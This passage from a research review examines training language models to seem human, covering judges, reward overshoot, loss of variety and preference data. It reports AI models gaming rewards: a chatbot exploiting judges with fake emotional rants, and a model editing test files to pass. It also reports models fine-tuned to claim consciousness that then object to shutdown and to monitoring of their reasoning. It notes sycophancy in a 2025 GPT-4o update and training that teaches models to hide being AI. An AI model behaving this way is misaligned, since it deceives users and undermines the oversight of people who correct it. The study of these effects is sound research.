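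Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that a judge trained only on the latest messages can also forget older faults. If a model moves from invented answers to unhelpful refusals, its judge no longer trains on invented answers and may stop penalising them when they return. When they filled half of each of the judge's training batches with earlier answers, its accuracy on new answers fell below chance once during training, compared with six times without the earlier answers.

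But old examples can bring back some of the overshoot. If half of the judge's machine-written examples in the slang case always came from the starting model, training with the log-ratio reward and no penalty would settle at 58% slang, because only then would the machine examples average 30%. Ma and colleagues limit this by replacing the oldest examples as training proceeds.

Damani and colleagues also had to depart from the theory in how they trained the judge. The proof assumes an optimal judge, but they updated theirs only when its accuracy fell below 80%, to stop it getting too far ahead of the model. When the judge read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely. Giving the judge summaries of plot, style and tone made training steadier, but a model can learn to match only what the summaries contain. They say that careful engineering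 reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes another difficulty. Training a judge to separate the model's answers from the target's does not require it to preserve differences among the model's own answers. The model's answers can then receive nearly equal scores, so small random errors determine which ones training reinforces.

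### The loss of variety between people

People write in different ways, but a model that maximises a humanness score produces only the kind of message that scores highest. Suppose that judges give a higher score for each of five independent traits, and that each trait appears in 30% of human messages. Only about one human message in 400 has all five, but the model's messages will have all five every time. Some real person may well write like that, but the model's output as a whole lacks the variety of human writing.

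*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such narrowing of a model's outputs, called mode collapse, follows from maximising average reward itself, not merely from a failure to explore alternatives. Penalising the model for departing from its starting point may not prevent it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that when this penalty is weak, even the optimal model tends to concentrate on a few outputs. If judges also favour typical wording, as they may in ordinary preference data, the range of outputs will narrow further.

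Damani and colleagues measured this kind of overshoot in story generation, though they rewarded quality instead of humanness. A fixed language model judged whether each generated story was better than a human one. After training, more than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% were overly descriptive, which was very rare with the other training methods. The model's stories also varied the least across 15 features such as genre, pacing and tone. The judge evidently rated some ominous stories highly, and training made the model usually write in a tone that people use only occasionally.

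A model can match the overall rate of a behaviour without writing like any individual. Imagine that 30% of people always use slang and the rest never do. A model that used slang in 30% of its messages in every conversation would have exactly the right average, but it would write like none of these people. A judge given only single messages can't detect this, however often developers retrain it. It would need several messages by the same writer and data on how much writers differ from one another.

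### When the argument fails

A model overshoots human behaviour only if training optimises the score strongly enough. In the penalty table, an accurate judge at b = 2 raises slang only from 2% to 9%, and even the mistaken judge leaves the model well short of the human rate of 30%. Stopping training early can also prevent overshoot.

A heavier penalty does not reliably prevent overshoot. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested a strong penalty, b = 0.3, on several tasks. On PantryPlan, the model kept its variety and solved 82.5% of problems in at least one of eight attempts. On MathIR, a mathematical task, the same penalty reduced the share solved in eight attempts to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that had the model rehearse varied solutions it had already found.

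Damani and colleagues also found that raising the penalty on their quality reward kept stories only somewhat closer to human ones and greatly reduced their quality. They point out that the penalty compares probabilities token by token, while traits such as tone belong to a whole text. A model can change its tone considerably while most of its word choices remain probable under the starting model.

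A cap on the reward, like that of Wang and colleagues, limits how strongly the model shows a trait within a reply. Once one slang word has brought the reply to the cap, a second earns nothing. The cap does much less to limit how often the model shows the trait. Suppose the judge gives 7 when only the model's reply has slang, 1 when only the person's does, and 4 when they are alike. With the cap at 5, a slangy reply still earns 0.62 on average and a plain one 0.35. Without the cap, the slangy reply would earn 0.85, so the cap roughly halves the advantage of slang, but using slang in every reply is still the best policy. A cap removes the incentive entirely only if ordinary human replies, including plain ones, already earn the maximum.

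The argument fails most completely when the objective is to match a distribution. Supervised fine-tuning on human messages is the simplest case. If a model gives slang a probability of s, the average log-probability it assigns to what people actually wrote is

0.30 × log s + 0.70 × log(1 − s),

which is highest at exactly s = 0.30. Using more slang than people do lowers it. Developers can also add a matching term to a reward, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that this preserved a variety of solutions in reasoning tasks.

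A model trained to match human writing can still go wrong in long texts, because it learns from human sentences but must continue from its own. When Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on human stories, its stories became incoherent and repetitive, and moved further from the human ones in features such as tone and pacing. Training against the retrained judge with no reward for quality kept the stories close to the human distribution but improved their quality only slightly.

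## Models trained directly to seem human

Several groups have trained models on a score for seeming human. The rewards range from a judgment of whether a single message seems human to a comparison with what a real person wrote. All the groups report gains on their own measures. It is harder to tell whether the models became more like people, because most of the tests compare models with one another or collect more judgments of whether they seem human.

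### Verdicts on single messages

*Echo-N1* describes a companion chatbot that the start-up NatureSelect built from Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The developers wanted it to talk like a friend, so they had a leading language model label its messages as human or machine and rewarded only those labelled human.

The chatbot learned to produce emotional outbursts. In one, it begins by asking "Secular morality?" twice, calls morality a shackle, declares the listener a hero and trails off into "you, you, you". When the developers gave this passage to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it classified the text as human with a confidence of 95 out of 100, even though their prompt had warned that fragmented phrases and exaggerated emotion could be signs of AI. Gemini's explanation mentioned both features but treated them as signs of a person overcome by feeling, in contrast to the neat, polished writing it associated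 with AI.

The passage is nothing like the shy, slangy character that convinced human judges, and the developers say that people find such cases trivial to recognise. So the chatbot had exploited a weakness in model judges rather than matched people's shared idea of what humans are like. Gemini's reasoning still resembles a stereotype, because it started from a real difference (people write less tidily than AI) and applied it no matter how untidy the text was.

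The developers collected these exploited outputs by hand and used them to test several judges. They also trained two judges on messages labelled with their true source. One saw only the message, and the other also saw the conversation before it. The table shows how often each judge was right.

| Judge | Ordinary test messages | Exploited outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 28% |
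| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% | 32% |
| Own judge, message only | 91% | 91% |
| Own judge, with conversation | 89% | 31% |

The message-only judge failed badly in training, although these figures make it look much the safer of the two. The chatbot learned to write natural-sounding messages that ignored the logic of the conversation, and the message-only judge could not detect this. The developers could use only the judge that read the conversation, even though it missed two thirds of the old exploits. Success at catching past exploits is evidently a poor guide to how well a judge will work in training, because training pushes the model towards new ones.

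To make that judge take the conversation into account, the developers included training examples in which they replaced the user's last message with one from a different dialogue. The replies in these examples still sounded human but no longer fitted what came before them.

The human examples were also unusual. Paid annotators had chatted in pairs over four or five days, and curators then corrected their typos and removed their verbal tics. A judge trained on such text is unlikely to learn to reward typos, which several other judges treat as a leading sign of a human. The chatbot was therefore trained to resemble edited conversation between annotators, which is narrower than human conversation in general.

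The measured gain in humanness was small. On CharacterEval, a Chinese role-play benchmark, the original model scored 2.85 for human-likeness. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 3.08, and reinforcement learning added another 0.04. The reinforcement learning step combined the humanness reward with one for empathy, so the 0.04 may not be due to the humanness reward. The benchmark results compare the chatbot with other models, not with people.

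### Traits from Turing test transcripts

The reward in *HAL* is much easier to inspect. When GPT-5 read the three-party transcripts in pairs, it picked the human 65% of the time. Hasan and colleagues then had it rate each conversation separately on the traits it had named as human, and fitted weights to those ratings to predict whether the witness was human. The resulting score classified 77% of conversations correctly without comparing the two witnesses, so GPT-5's ratings contained better evidence than it had used in its paired judgments.

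Nine of the final 16 traits received negative weights, so they lower the humanness score, even though GPT-5 had named them as signs of a human. The table lists ten of the 16.

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | 1.37 |
| Small typos and uneven punctuation | 0.71 |
| Lower-case texting style | 0.47 |
| Simple personal reasons for choices | 0.34 |
| Slang and abbreviations | −0.22 |
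| Emojis and playful spellings | −0.25 |
| Playful humour | −0.31 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Niche references from personal memory | −0.50 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

Slang may count against a witness here because many of the machine witnesses in these transcripts were instructed to use it. But the traits overlap, since someone who writes briefly and in lower case probably uses slang too. The negative weight therefore means only that slang was a sign of a machine after accounting for the other traits, not that people used less slang than the machines did. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the negative weights make single traits hard to interpret.

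Fitting the weights to the true labels kept the reward from simply copying GPT-5's judgments of what seems human. It didn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, because the score keeps rising as replies get shorter and more careless. A model that maximised it would write short, sloppy messages and never joke or ask a question back, though hardly anyone talks like that all the time.

Hasan and colleagues checked the score on 146 conversations from a study of cancer communication, in which doctors talked to patients played by human actors or by GPT-3.5. The human patients averaged −1.66 and the AI patients −4.68. A randomly chosen human patient would outscore a randomly chosen AI patient about 91% of the time. GPT-3.5 is easy to tell from a human, but the result shows that the score can work outside the Turing test.

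Hasan and colleagues then trained seven models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, to play patients. The score rose in all seven and was still rising in most when training ended. Model size made no clear difference. Most of the trained models still averaged below zero, which the researchers attribute to the difference between medical talk and Turing test chat. But the human patients also averaged below zero, so a negative score doesn't show that a model fell short of people. The researchers compare each model's score only with its own score before training. Comparing the trained models with the human patients would have been a first test for overshoot.

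The training data may also have partly taught the models to write less like GPT-4.1 rather than more like humans. On the conversations written for training, Llama 3.1 405B averaged −2.69 and GPT-4.1 averaged −5.38, so Llama's conversations would often have been preferred in a pair.

Hasan and colleagues examined the traits separately for one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Brevity changed the most, as its weight would suggest. The model's conversations also became more alike in brevity, follow-up questions, staying on topic and direct answers about itself, but more varied in slang and references to recent activity. The narrowing fits the prediction that maximising a score reduces variety, but without the same ratings for people, it isn't clear whether the model ended up less varied than people.

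Sixty-nine people on Prolific then judged the trained Qwen model. They played doctors and talked to two chatbots side by side, both playing the same patient, then rated which seemed more human. Over 326 comparisons in total, the trained model won 62% of its comparisons, the original Qwen model 54% and GPT-4o-mini 34%, with partial credit for uncertain answers. After adjusting for each model's opponents, the trained model would be expected to beat the original only about 55% of the time. No human patient took part, so the experiment could show whether training made the model seem more human, but not whether it seemed more human than a real person.

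Afterwards, 55 participants described what they had looked for. Twenty-two mentioned brevity, 18 known AI habits such as long dashes, 17 excessive politeness or formality, and 11 imperfections or filler words. Participants said they used some of the same cues that the reward favours, and many of the cues they mentioned describe AI rather than people.

### Comparison with a real user's reply

Wang and colleagues tied the reward to the words of a particular person. They used chatbot conversations from 1,288 people and Reddit threads involving 1,282 users. They trained Qwen3-8B to write a user's next message, given a few of that user's earlier conversations and a short description of their habits. The model first learned to imitate real replies. It then wrote four candidate replies at a time, which a much larger Qwen model scored as judge. Training reinforced the candidates that scored above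 the group's average.

Besides capping the reward, Wang and colleagues took other steps to keep the model from exploiting it. A chat reply lost points if it was less than 0.6 or more than 1.4 times as long as the real one, and the limits were tighter on Reddit. They also told the judge to mark down text copied from the user's history, replies written from the wrong speaker's point of view, and stock openings such as "the real issue is". Instructions this specific suggest that earlier versions of the model had used these tricks. For the final evaluation, they used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that the model couldn't benefit from having learned what the training judge rewarded.

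They also recruited 360 people to read a user's history and pick which of two replies that user had written. The table shows how often participants chose the model's reply over the real one, with margins of error of about 5 or 6 percentage points.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Imitation, then reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Imitation, then Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

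On Reddit, the model did as well as a perfect imitator would, but so did a model rewarded for saying roughly what the user had said. On chat, people preferred the model to the real user. This lead was similar to GPT-4.5's lead over real people but smaller, and it arose even though the reward was capped and these judges could compare each reply with the real user's earlier messages.

Wang and colleagues suggest that their human judges may have been unreliable. They compared the majority vote of about six people with Sonnet's verdict for 50 users in each setting. Sonnet was at least as accurate in most conditions, and the model trained with the Turing reward was the hardest to detect for both. But carelessness would only push the human judges towards 50%, so it can't explain why they chose the model 57% of the time.

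Wang and colleagues had Claude score how specifically each reply engaged with the conversation and how well it fitted the user's known behaviour. On chat, the trained model scored higher than the real users, which points to a real difference in behaviour that may have misled the judges. In one example, the real user changed the subject while every model kept to the topic of the previous answer. People talking to a chatbot often change the subject, so a model that always follows up will look attentive without resembling them. This is the closest the study comes to measuring an overshoot, though it depends on a model's ratings and other kinds of training also raised the score.

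Another comparison suggests that the training taught the model more than how to seem human. Claude rated how much of the real reply's content each generated reply contained. The model trained with the Turing reward scored higher than the one trained by imitation alone, and about as high as the one trained specifically for similar content. By contrast, in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, training with a judge's reward lowered the probability that the model gave to people's real replies. The two measures differ, since a model can produce a reply with the right content while giving a low probability to the real reply's exact words. Wang and colleagues' judge was also shown the real reply, which may have kept the model closer to what people actually said.

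### A judge trained alongside the model

Damani and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that such training can make a model more like people. Their method, VARL, retrains the judge as the model changes, which helps to correct overshoot. It combines the judge's score with a test of whether the output is any good:

reward = C × D

C is 1 if the output passes the test and 0 if it fails, and D is the judge's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. An output that fails the test therefore receives no reward, even if it convincingly imitates a person's mistake.

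One task was repairing faulty programs. People usually fix a bug by changing a few characters or lines. The researchers trained on about 22,000 human repairs and counted how many tokens each repair added or removed. A model rewarded only for passing the tests learned to rewrite whole programs, even though it was instructed not to. VARL raised the share of successful repairs from 50% to 65% while keeping the distribution of edit sizes close to the human one. A model trained on the judge's score alone also made small edits, but it fixed no more bugs than before.

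This comparison with real behaviour covers the whole distribution, not only the average. The judge didn't reward the smallest possible edit every time, as one with a crude standard for human repairs might have, perhaps because a retrained judge would soon have identified tiny edits as the model's.

In story writing, GPT-5.5 preferred the model's stories to human ones 2% of the time before VARL training and 22% after. Training on the preference alone achieved a slightly higher win rate, but that model's stories became ominous and overwritten. VARL's stories remained more varied and closer to the human ones on the 15 features the researchers measured. Some of those features also appeared in the summaries the judge had read, so the evaluation partly measured what the training had targeted.

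In the arithmetic task, the model could cheat by editing the test file. When Damani and colleagues added the two parts of the reward, cheating still earned the point for passing the test, however suspicious the judge was. They multiplied the parts so that an output the judge recognised as the model's would earn almost nothing. VARL solved 60% of the problems, up from 20%, and cheated about 1% of the time, compared with over 96% for models trained with only the test reward and various penalties. However, the model was imitating examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, not from people.

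Unlike the other systems, VARL used a judge trained on who had written each text, not on people's opinions of it. Damani and colleagues also didn't ask people whether the stories or repairs seemed human. Both choices limit what VARL can show about judged humanlikeness. The results are good evidence that a classifier trained on true sources can make a model behave more like humans, but a classifier trained on people's verdicts might have a different effect.

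### Ratings of synthetic speech

*GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that Meta trained on listeners' ratings of synthetic conversations. The listeners scored each recording from 1 to 5 for overall human-likeness and for qualities such as intonation and pacing. The reward model describes the pitch, loudness and length of the vowels, then reasons from these descriptions to a rating. Meta used it to make a speech model sound more natural.

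The listeners agreed only moderately with one another. When the researchers split each recording's raters into two groups, the correlation between the groups' average ratings was 0.53. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were essentially unrelated to the listeners' ratings, with a correlation of −0.05 on the main test, so an untrained judge would again be a poor source of reward. All of the rated speech was synthetic, so the listeners were comparing it with their own idea of how people sound. A reward learned from such ratings can rank machines, but without recorded human speech for comparison, it can't show where improvement should stop.

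### Training models to say that they feel

The systems described so far mostly reward manner, but a model can also learn what to claim about itself. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) trained five small models to describe feelings, intentions and self-awareness. They wrote 100 questions, such as whether the model fears death or wants to go on existing, and used 90 of them for training. A copy of the original model rated each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it suggested inner experience. For contrast, they also trained each model in the opposite direction by reversing the sign of the reward.

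Both kinds of training worked. When asked whether it was anxious about its existence ending, a Qwen model trained towards inner experience said that it was, and called awareness of mortality "a fundamental part of being human". Its counterpart replied that as an AI it had no consciousness or emotions. The two models started from the same parameters, including the small set that training adjusted, so their opposite answers are evidence of how developers trained them and not of whether either feels anything. Ishikawa and colleagues do not try to settle whether AI has feelings.

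The reward measured how strongly an answer suggested inner experience, not how closely it resembled a human answer. A person asked whether they fear death may say "not really" and change the subject, and this judge would give that answer a low score. The experiment had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show how far the models overshot them, but a scale that gives its top mark for "very strong" inner experience rewards overshooting.

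The researchers then compared the two versions of each model on standard tests. In all five cases, the version trained towards feelings scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. It also scored 0.4 to 3.6 points lower on questions about social groups that couldn't be answered from the information given, but slightly higher when the information was sufficient. When a user suggested an answer, the version trained towards feelings was right more often, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. But when a user objected and asked whether the model was sure, the Gemma and Llama versions trained towards feelings changed their answers more often than their counterparts.

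These differences are mostly small, and both versions had changed from the original, so if one is less truthful than the other, part of the gap could come from the other having become more truthful. The results rule out a collapse in these models' abilities, which was the researchers' main worry, but they are weak evidence on whether learning to claim feelings makes a model less truthful in general.

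Training a model to describe itself in a more human way can change more than those descriptions, and the other effects might not show up on such tests. Ishikawa and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to claim to be conscious. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down and a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, although the training text contained neither. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models.

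### Claims to a body, a past or feelings

A language model's claim to have feelings is hard to assess because people disagree about whether an AI could have any. A claim that it grew up in Iowa or has sore feet is easier to assess, since it had no childhood and has no feet. Training can encourage either kind of claim if it scores well, and a false claim can score well if the judge treats personal details as a sign of a person and has no way to check them.

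Ishikawa and colleagues told their judge to ignore the body, the senses, AI identity and logical consistency. Claiming to have a body therefore did not directly affect a model's score. A model could also call itself an AI in one sentence and claim human experience in the next without affecting its score.

The weights in *HAL* suggest that it matters whether a reward is trained on true sources or on people's verdicts. References to personal memory had a weight of −0.50 and concrete personal details a weight of −0.19, so both were signs of a machine once the score accounted for the other traits. A reward trained on verdicts could well have given them positive weights, since the judges of online profiles treated words about family as human although machines used them just as often. A developer who trains on verdicts therefore has more reason to expect invented families and childhoods than one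 who trains on true sources, at least while machines still invent them.

Training a model to seem human arguably need not be deceptive, because whether a claim deceives depends on what the listener has been told. A novelist can write "I" for a character, and an actor can describe a pain he doesn't have. On this view, training a model to play people well is no worse than training an actor. The models in *HAL* played patients, and a student doctor who practises on one knows that there is no injured spine. A model that kept reminding the student it was software would be less useful and no more honest. Wang and colleagues likewise intend their model to stand in for users when researchers test other systems.

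Ishikawa and colleagues offer some support for this view. When asked whether they were human, their trained models clearly answered that they were AI. The models could apparently express anxiety about death without claiming to be human.

That result probably wouldn't carry over to a reward based on a Turing test. Ishikawa's judge ignored AI identity, so admitting to being an AI didn't lower the model's reward. A judge trying to identify the human would give that admission the lowest possible score, and the model would learn not to make it. A developer could still restore honesty with a separate rule that the model must answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks. But the actor's defence depends on an audience that knows about the role, and a Turing test rewards the model only when the judge mistakes it for a human.

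The same trained model can be used with people whether or not they know it is a model. Hasan and colleagues say there is no direct way to stop someone from using their method for impersonation or manipulation. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained to pass for a specific person is well suited to fraud, and call for watermarks and better detectors. Even a true detail from a system trained to resemble a particular user can mislead, because the user would seem to have written it.

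### What the systems share

The table lists the judge, the main safeguard and the comparison with people for each system.

| System | Judge during training | Main safeguard | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Echo-N1* | Classifier trained on true sources | Judge reads the conversation | None on the humanness benchmark |
| Hasan and colleagues | GPT-5 rating traits, with weights fitted to true sources | Readable weights | Human patients tested the score, not the trained models |
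| Wang and colleagues | Large Qwen model that sees the real reply | Capped reward and length limits | Verdicts, similarity of content and specificity |
| Damani and colleagues | Classifier retrained with the model | Retraining and a test of correctness | Edit sizes and story features |
| Shen and colleagues | Model trained on listeners' ratings | Reasoning from measured sound features | None in the ratings, since all the speech was synthetic |
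| Ishikawa and colleagues | Copy of the original model | Fixed judge and early stopping | None |

The chatbot that learned to rant is the clearest evidence that this training produces a performance, although its judge was a language model with its own biases. The chat results of Wang and colleagues are less dramatic but harder to dismiss. After training with several safeguards, their model beat real users in human judgements and kept to the topic more closely than those users did. The narrowing in *HAL* also supports the idea of a performance, but there is no human baseline to compare it with.

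By contrast, Damani and colleagues' training produced human-sized repairs and varied stories, and people chose the Reddit model exactly half the time. Wang's chat model was also partly successful, since its replies became closer in content to the real ones. In all these successes, real human output was part of the reward, either as examples for the judge to learn from or as a reply to beat. Echo-N1's message-only judge also had human examples, but the chatbot still exploited it, so such examples aren't enough by themselves.

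None of these experiments used people's verdicts on text as the reward and then compared the trained model's traits with those of a stated human population. *HAL* has the transcripts needed for such a test. Researchers could fit one set of weights to predict who was human and another to predict whom the judges picked, train a copy of the same model on each, and count typos, slang and personal claims in both models and in the human witnesses. If only the model trained on verdicts overshot the human counts, the cause would be the judges' beliefs about people. If both overshot by the same amount, the cause would more likely be the maximisation itself.

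## Whether ordinary preference training pushes the same way

Developers train most assistants on which answer people prefer, without asking which one seems human. Maximising either kind of score can exaggerate what judges favour, so ordinary preference training could also produce a caricature, though usually of an assistant rather than a human. People choosing the better answer mostly favour different things from people trying to identify the human. They tend to like plain, conventional answers, and sometimes answers that agree with them.

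### Human-like tone in preference data

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human the tone of a text is by using GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate who is likely to have said it. For a text s, the score is

HumT(s) = log { [P("He said s") + P("She said s")] / P("It said s") }.

A higher score means the text sounds more like a particular person and less like an impersonal source. For example, "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below it. The score uses only the first 300 characters, so it depends heavily on how an answer opens. Four annotators labelled text samples as human-like or not, and their labels generally matched the scores.

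Cheng and colleagues scored over 400,000 examples from five datasets that record which of two answers a judge preferred. In all five, the preferred answers had a less human tone. The gap was largest in PRISM, a collection of conversations, many about contested values, with 1,500 people in 75 countries. The preferred answers there scored 0.04 on average and the rejected ones 0.08, so the ratio inside the logarithm was about 4% lower for the preferred answers. The difference is small, but accuracy, clarity and safety also affect these choices and could easily have hidden it. Participants' age, gender, race and familiarity with language models made no significant difference. Greetings were the only PRISM topic where the preferred answers sounded more human, by 3%, but this could be chance.

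The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs, and its tone became less human. This is the paper's most direct evidence about what ordinary preference training does. Training on 500 pairs picked so that the preferred answer had the lower score made the tone even less human. Participants compared this second model with the original on 500 prompts and preferred the new model's answer for 40% of them and the original's for 36%. The difference could be chance, so the experiment shows that a less human tone did the model little harm with participants, but not that they wanted it. Those who liked the new answers called them clearer and more to the point. One of them disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry", since an AI has no feelings.

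People's answers had a more human tone than models' answers to the same prompts. On this measure, preference training moves a model further from people. Yet models' answers sounded more human than ordinary web text, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. These findings can both be true if supervised examples teach the model to converse and preference data then favour the drier of two conversational answers. Web pages are also a different genre from chat replies, so comparing the two is weak evidence about the effects of training.

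The score differs somewhat from a Turing test in what it counts as human-like. One of the paper's examples of an extremely human-like tone is a reply that begins "Happy to help!" before naming the capital of Malawi. A Turing test judge would probably take that reply for a chatbot's, since some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude. So part of the "human-like" tone that people rated lower is the chattiness of an eager assistant. The results are good evidence that people prefer plain answers to chatty ones, but weaker evidence that they prefer answers a judge would call machine-written.

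### Answers that people like better and recognise as AI

Experiments in which the same people judged both quality and source give a cleaner comparison. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A student wrote one passage in each pair, and GPT-4 wrote the other.

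Participants first rated the passages without knowing that a machine had written any, and only seven guessed it. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, trustworthy and virtuous than the students', though no more compassionate. The average participant also agreed with GPT-4 in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student, even though the researchers had chosen the best passages from 68 students.

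The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them which one. Participants were right 71% of the time on average, and four in five were right more than half the time. A reward based on their ratings would therefore have favoured GPT-4, while one based on which passage they thought was human would have favoured the students.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's passages by their quality. If readers expect a machine to reason better than an undergraduate, improving an answer makes it seem less human, and rewarding preferred answers conflicts directly with rewarding judged humanlikeness. But the reasons participants gave most often were word choice and length, and GPT-4's passages were somewhat longer. Participants gave these reasons only after learning that one passage was a machine's. The researchers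 also didn't ask GPT-4 to imitate a person, so the result applies to an assistant writing in its usual manner.

In *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), 230 people judged answers to everyday choices and moral dilemmas, some written by people and some by versions of GPT-3.5. Participants preferred the models' justifications in the most emotional dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. For everyday choices, such as when to buy a computer, they preferred people's justifications. In every type of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI. This remained true after the researchers shortened the AI's answers and added typos.

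Participants formed these beliefs themselves, and someone who disagrees with an answer may conclude for that reason that a machine wrote it. Experiments that assign the label avoid this problem. In a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, 1,682 people rated short stories by ChatGPT and by published authors, with labels that were sometimes false. According to a news report by Darth Sahara (2026), *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* ("ChatGPT Outdid People in an Experiment on Story Quality"), stories labelled as human-written were rated higher whoever had written them, and ChatGPT's stories with a false human label were rated highest. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) puts the overall advantage of the AI stories at 6% for quality and 8% for engagement. PsyPost reports that in sixteen further experiments,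 with 27,491 participants in total, people consistently devalued creative writing labelled as AI-written.

This dislike of AI probably does little to push assistants towards seeming human in ordinary preference training. The person choosing between two answers usually knows that both came from a model, so any penalty for being an AI applies to both. Human touches may even count against an answer, as they did for the participant who objected to an AI saying sorry.

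Sears and Weisberg's results also include a case where the two signals may agree. When 424 readers guessed the source of an unlabelled story, they were right only 40% of the time, so they tended to mistake one source for the other. A second group of 481 readers was near chance at 52%. If readers both prefer an AI's stories and take them for human work, training on either judgement would favour the AI. But the main experiment used only three stories of each kind, so a different choice could change the result.

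Preference training has not been enough to make assistants seem human in conversation. Without a persona prompt, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o seemed human to judges less often than real people did. This result doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because supervised examples also shape how an assistant talks.

### The preference for typical text

Preference data reward another quality that has little to do with seeming human, which is how predictable a text is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and trace it to findings in psychology that people like what is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward for an answer y as

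r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log p₀(y) + noise,

where r_true is how good the answer really is and p₀(y) is its probability under a base model, one that has learned only to predict text. If α is above zero, judges favour the more predictable of two equally good answers.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and found that the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

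Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, since a more predictable answer may also be clearer. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that improbable text is often defective and that forcing a model to write less predictably increases incoherence more than novelty. Some of the estimated bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for text that makes sense.

The effect on a trained model follows from the optimum under a penalty of strength b, which multiplies p₀(y) by exp(r(y) / b). The typicality term contributes exp(α × log p₀(y) / b), which is p₀(y) raised to the power α/b, so

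p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/b) × exp(r_true(y) / b).

Suppose the base model tells one joke three times as often as another and both are equally funny. If α equals b, the exponent is 2 and the trained model tells the first joke nine times as often. If the penalty is a fifth as strong, the exponent is 6 and the ratio becomes 729 to 1. A mild preference for the familiar can therefore remove nearly all variety among equally good answers. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the researchers estimated α using the average log-probability per token, so their estimates can't be used directly to predict the size of the effect in a real model.

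This bias exaggerates people in the opposite way from a stereotype. A stereotype overstates what distinguishes people from AI, while typicality bias overstates what is already common in the text people write. Take a base model that matches the invented population in which 30% of messages contain slang. With an exponent of 2 and no difference in quality, the trained model uses slang in

0.30² / (0.30² + 0.70²) = 16%

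of its messages. A humanness reward pushed slang above the human rate in the earlier example, and here a preference for the typical pushes it below. Both take the model away from the population, and both reduce variety.

Models lose variety in practice. When the researchers asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, it told the same joke about coffee getting mugged every time. Asking for five answers at once, each with its probability, brought back much of the variety. The table gives average diversity scores across the models tested, from 0 (all outputs alike in meaning) to 100 (the maximum).

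| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

More than half of the gain in each column comes from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that adding probabilities worked no better, and sometimes worse, than asking for all the answers. Whichever prompt works best, prompting can recover the variety, so training has evidently changed what the model says by default without erasing the alternatives.

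The same method made models more like people in one experiment that compared them with real people. *Verbalized Sampling* simulates conversations in which one person urges another to give money to a children's charity. When models played the person being asked, choosing each reply from several candidates brought the distribution of donations closer to what people had given. With this method, GPT-4.1 matched a small model trained on the real conversations, though its replies remained more complex than people's. Simulated donors also became more likely to resist or change their minds, as real donors do.

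Typicality bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that preference optimisation reduces diversity, but finds that models can be more varied than the target population, depending on the model and the data. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found little sign that replacing human judges with models would worsen the loss of diversity with each generation, as increasingly predictable models judged one another. Training after the base stage made models' own writing more predictable but hardly changed how much they favoured predictable writing as judges.

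### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case of preferences producing an unwanted character, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

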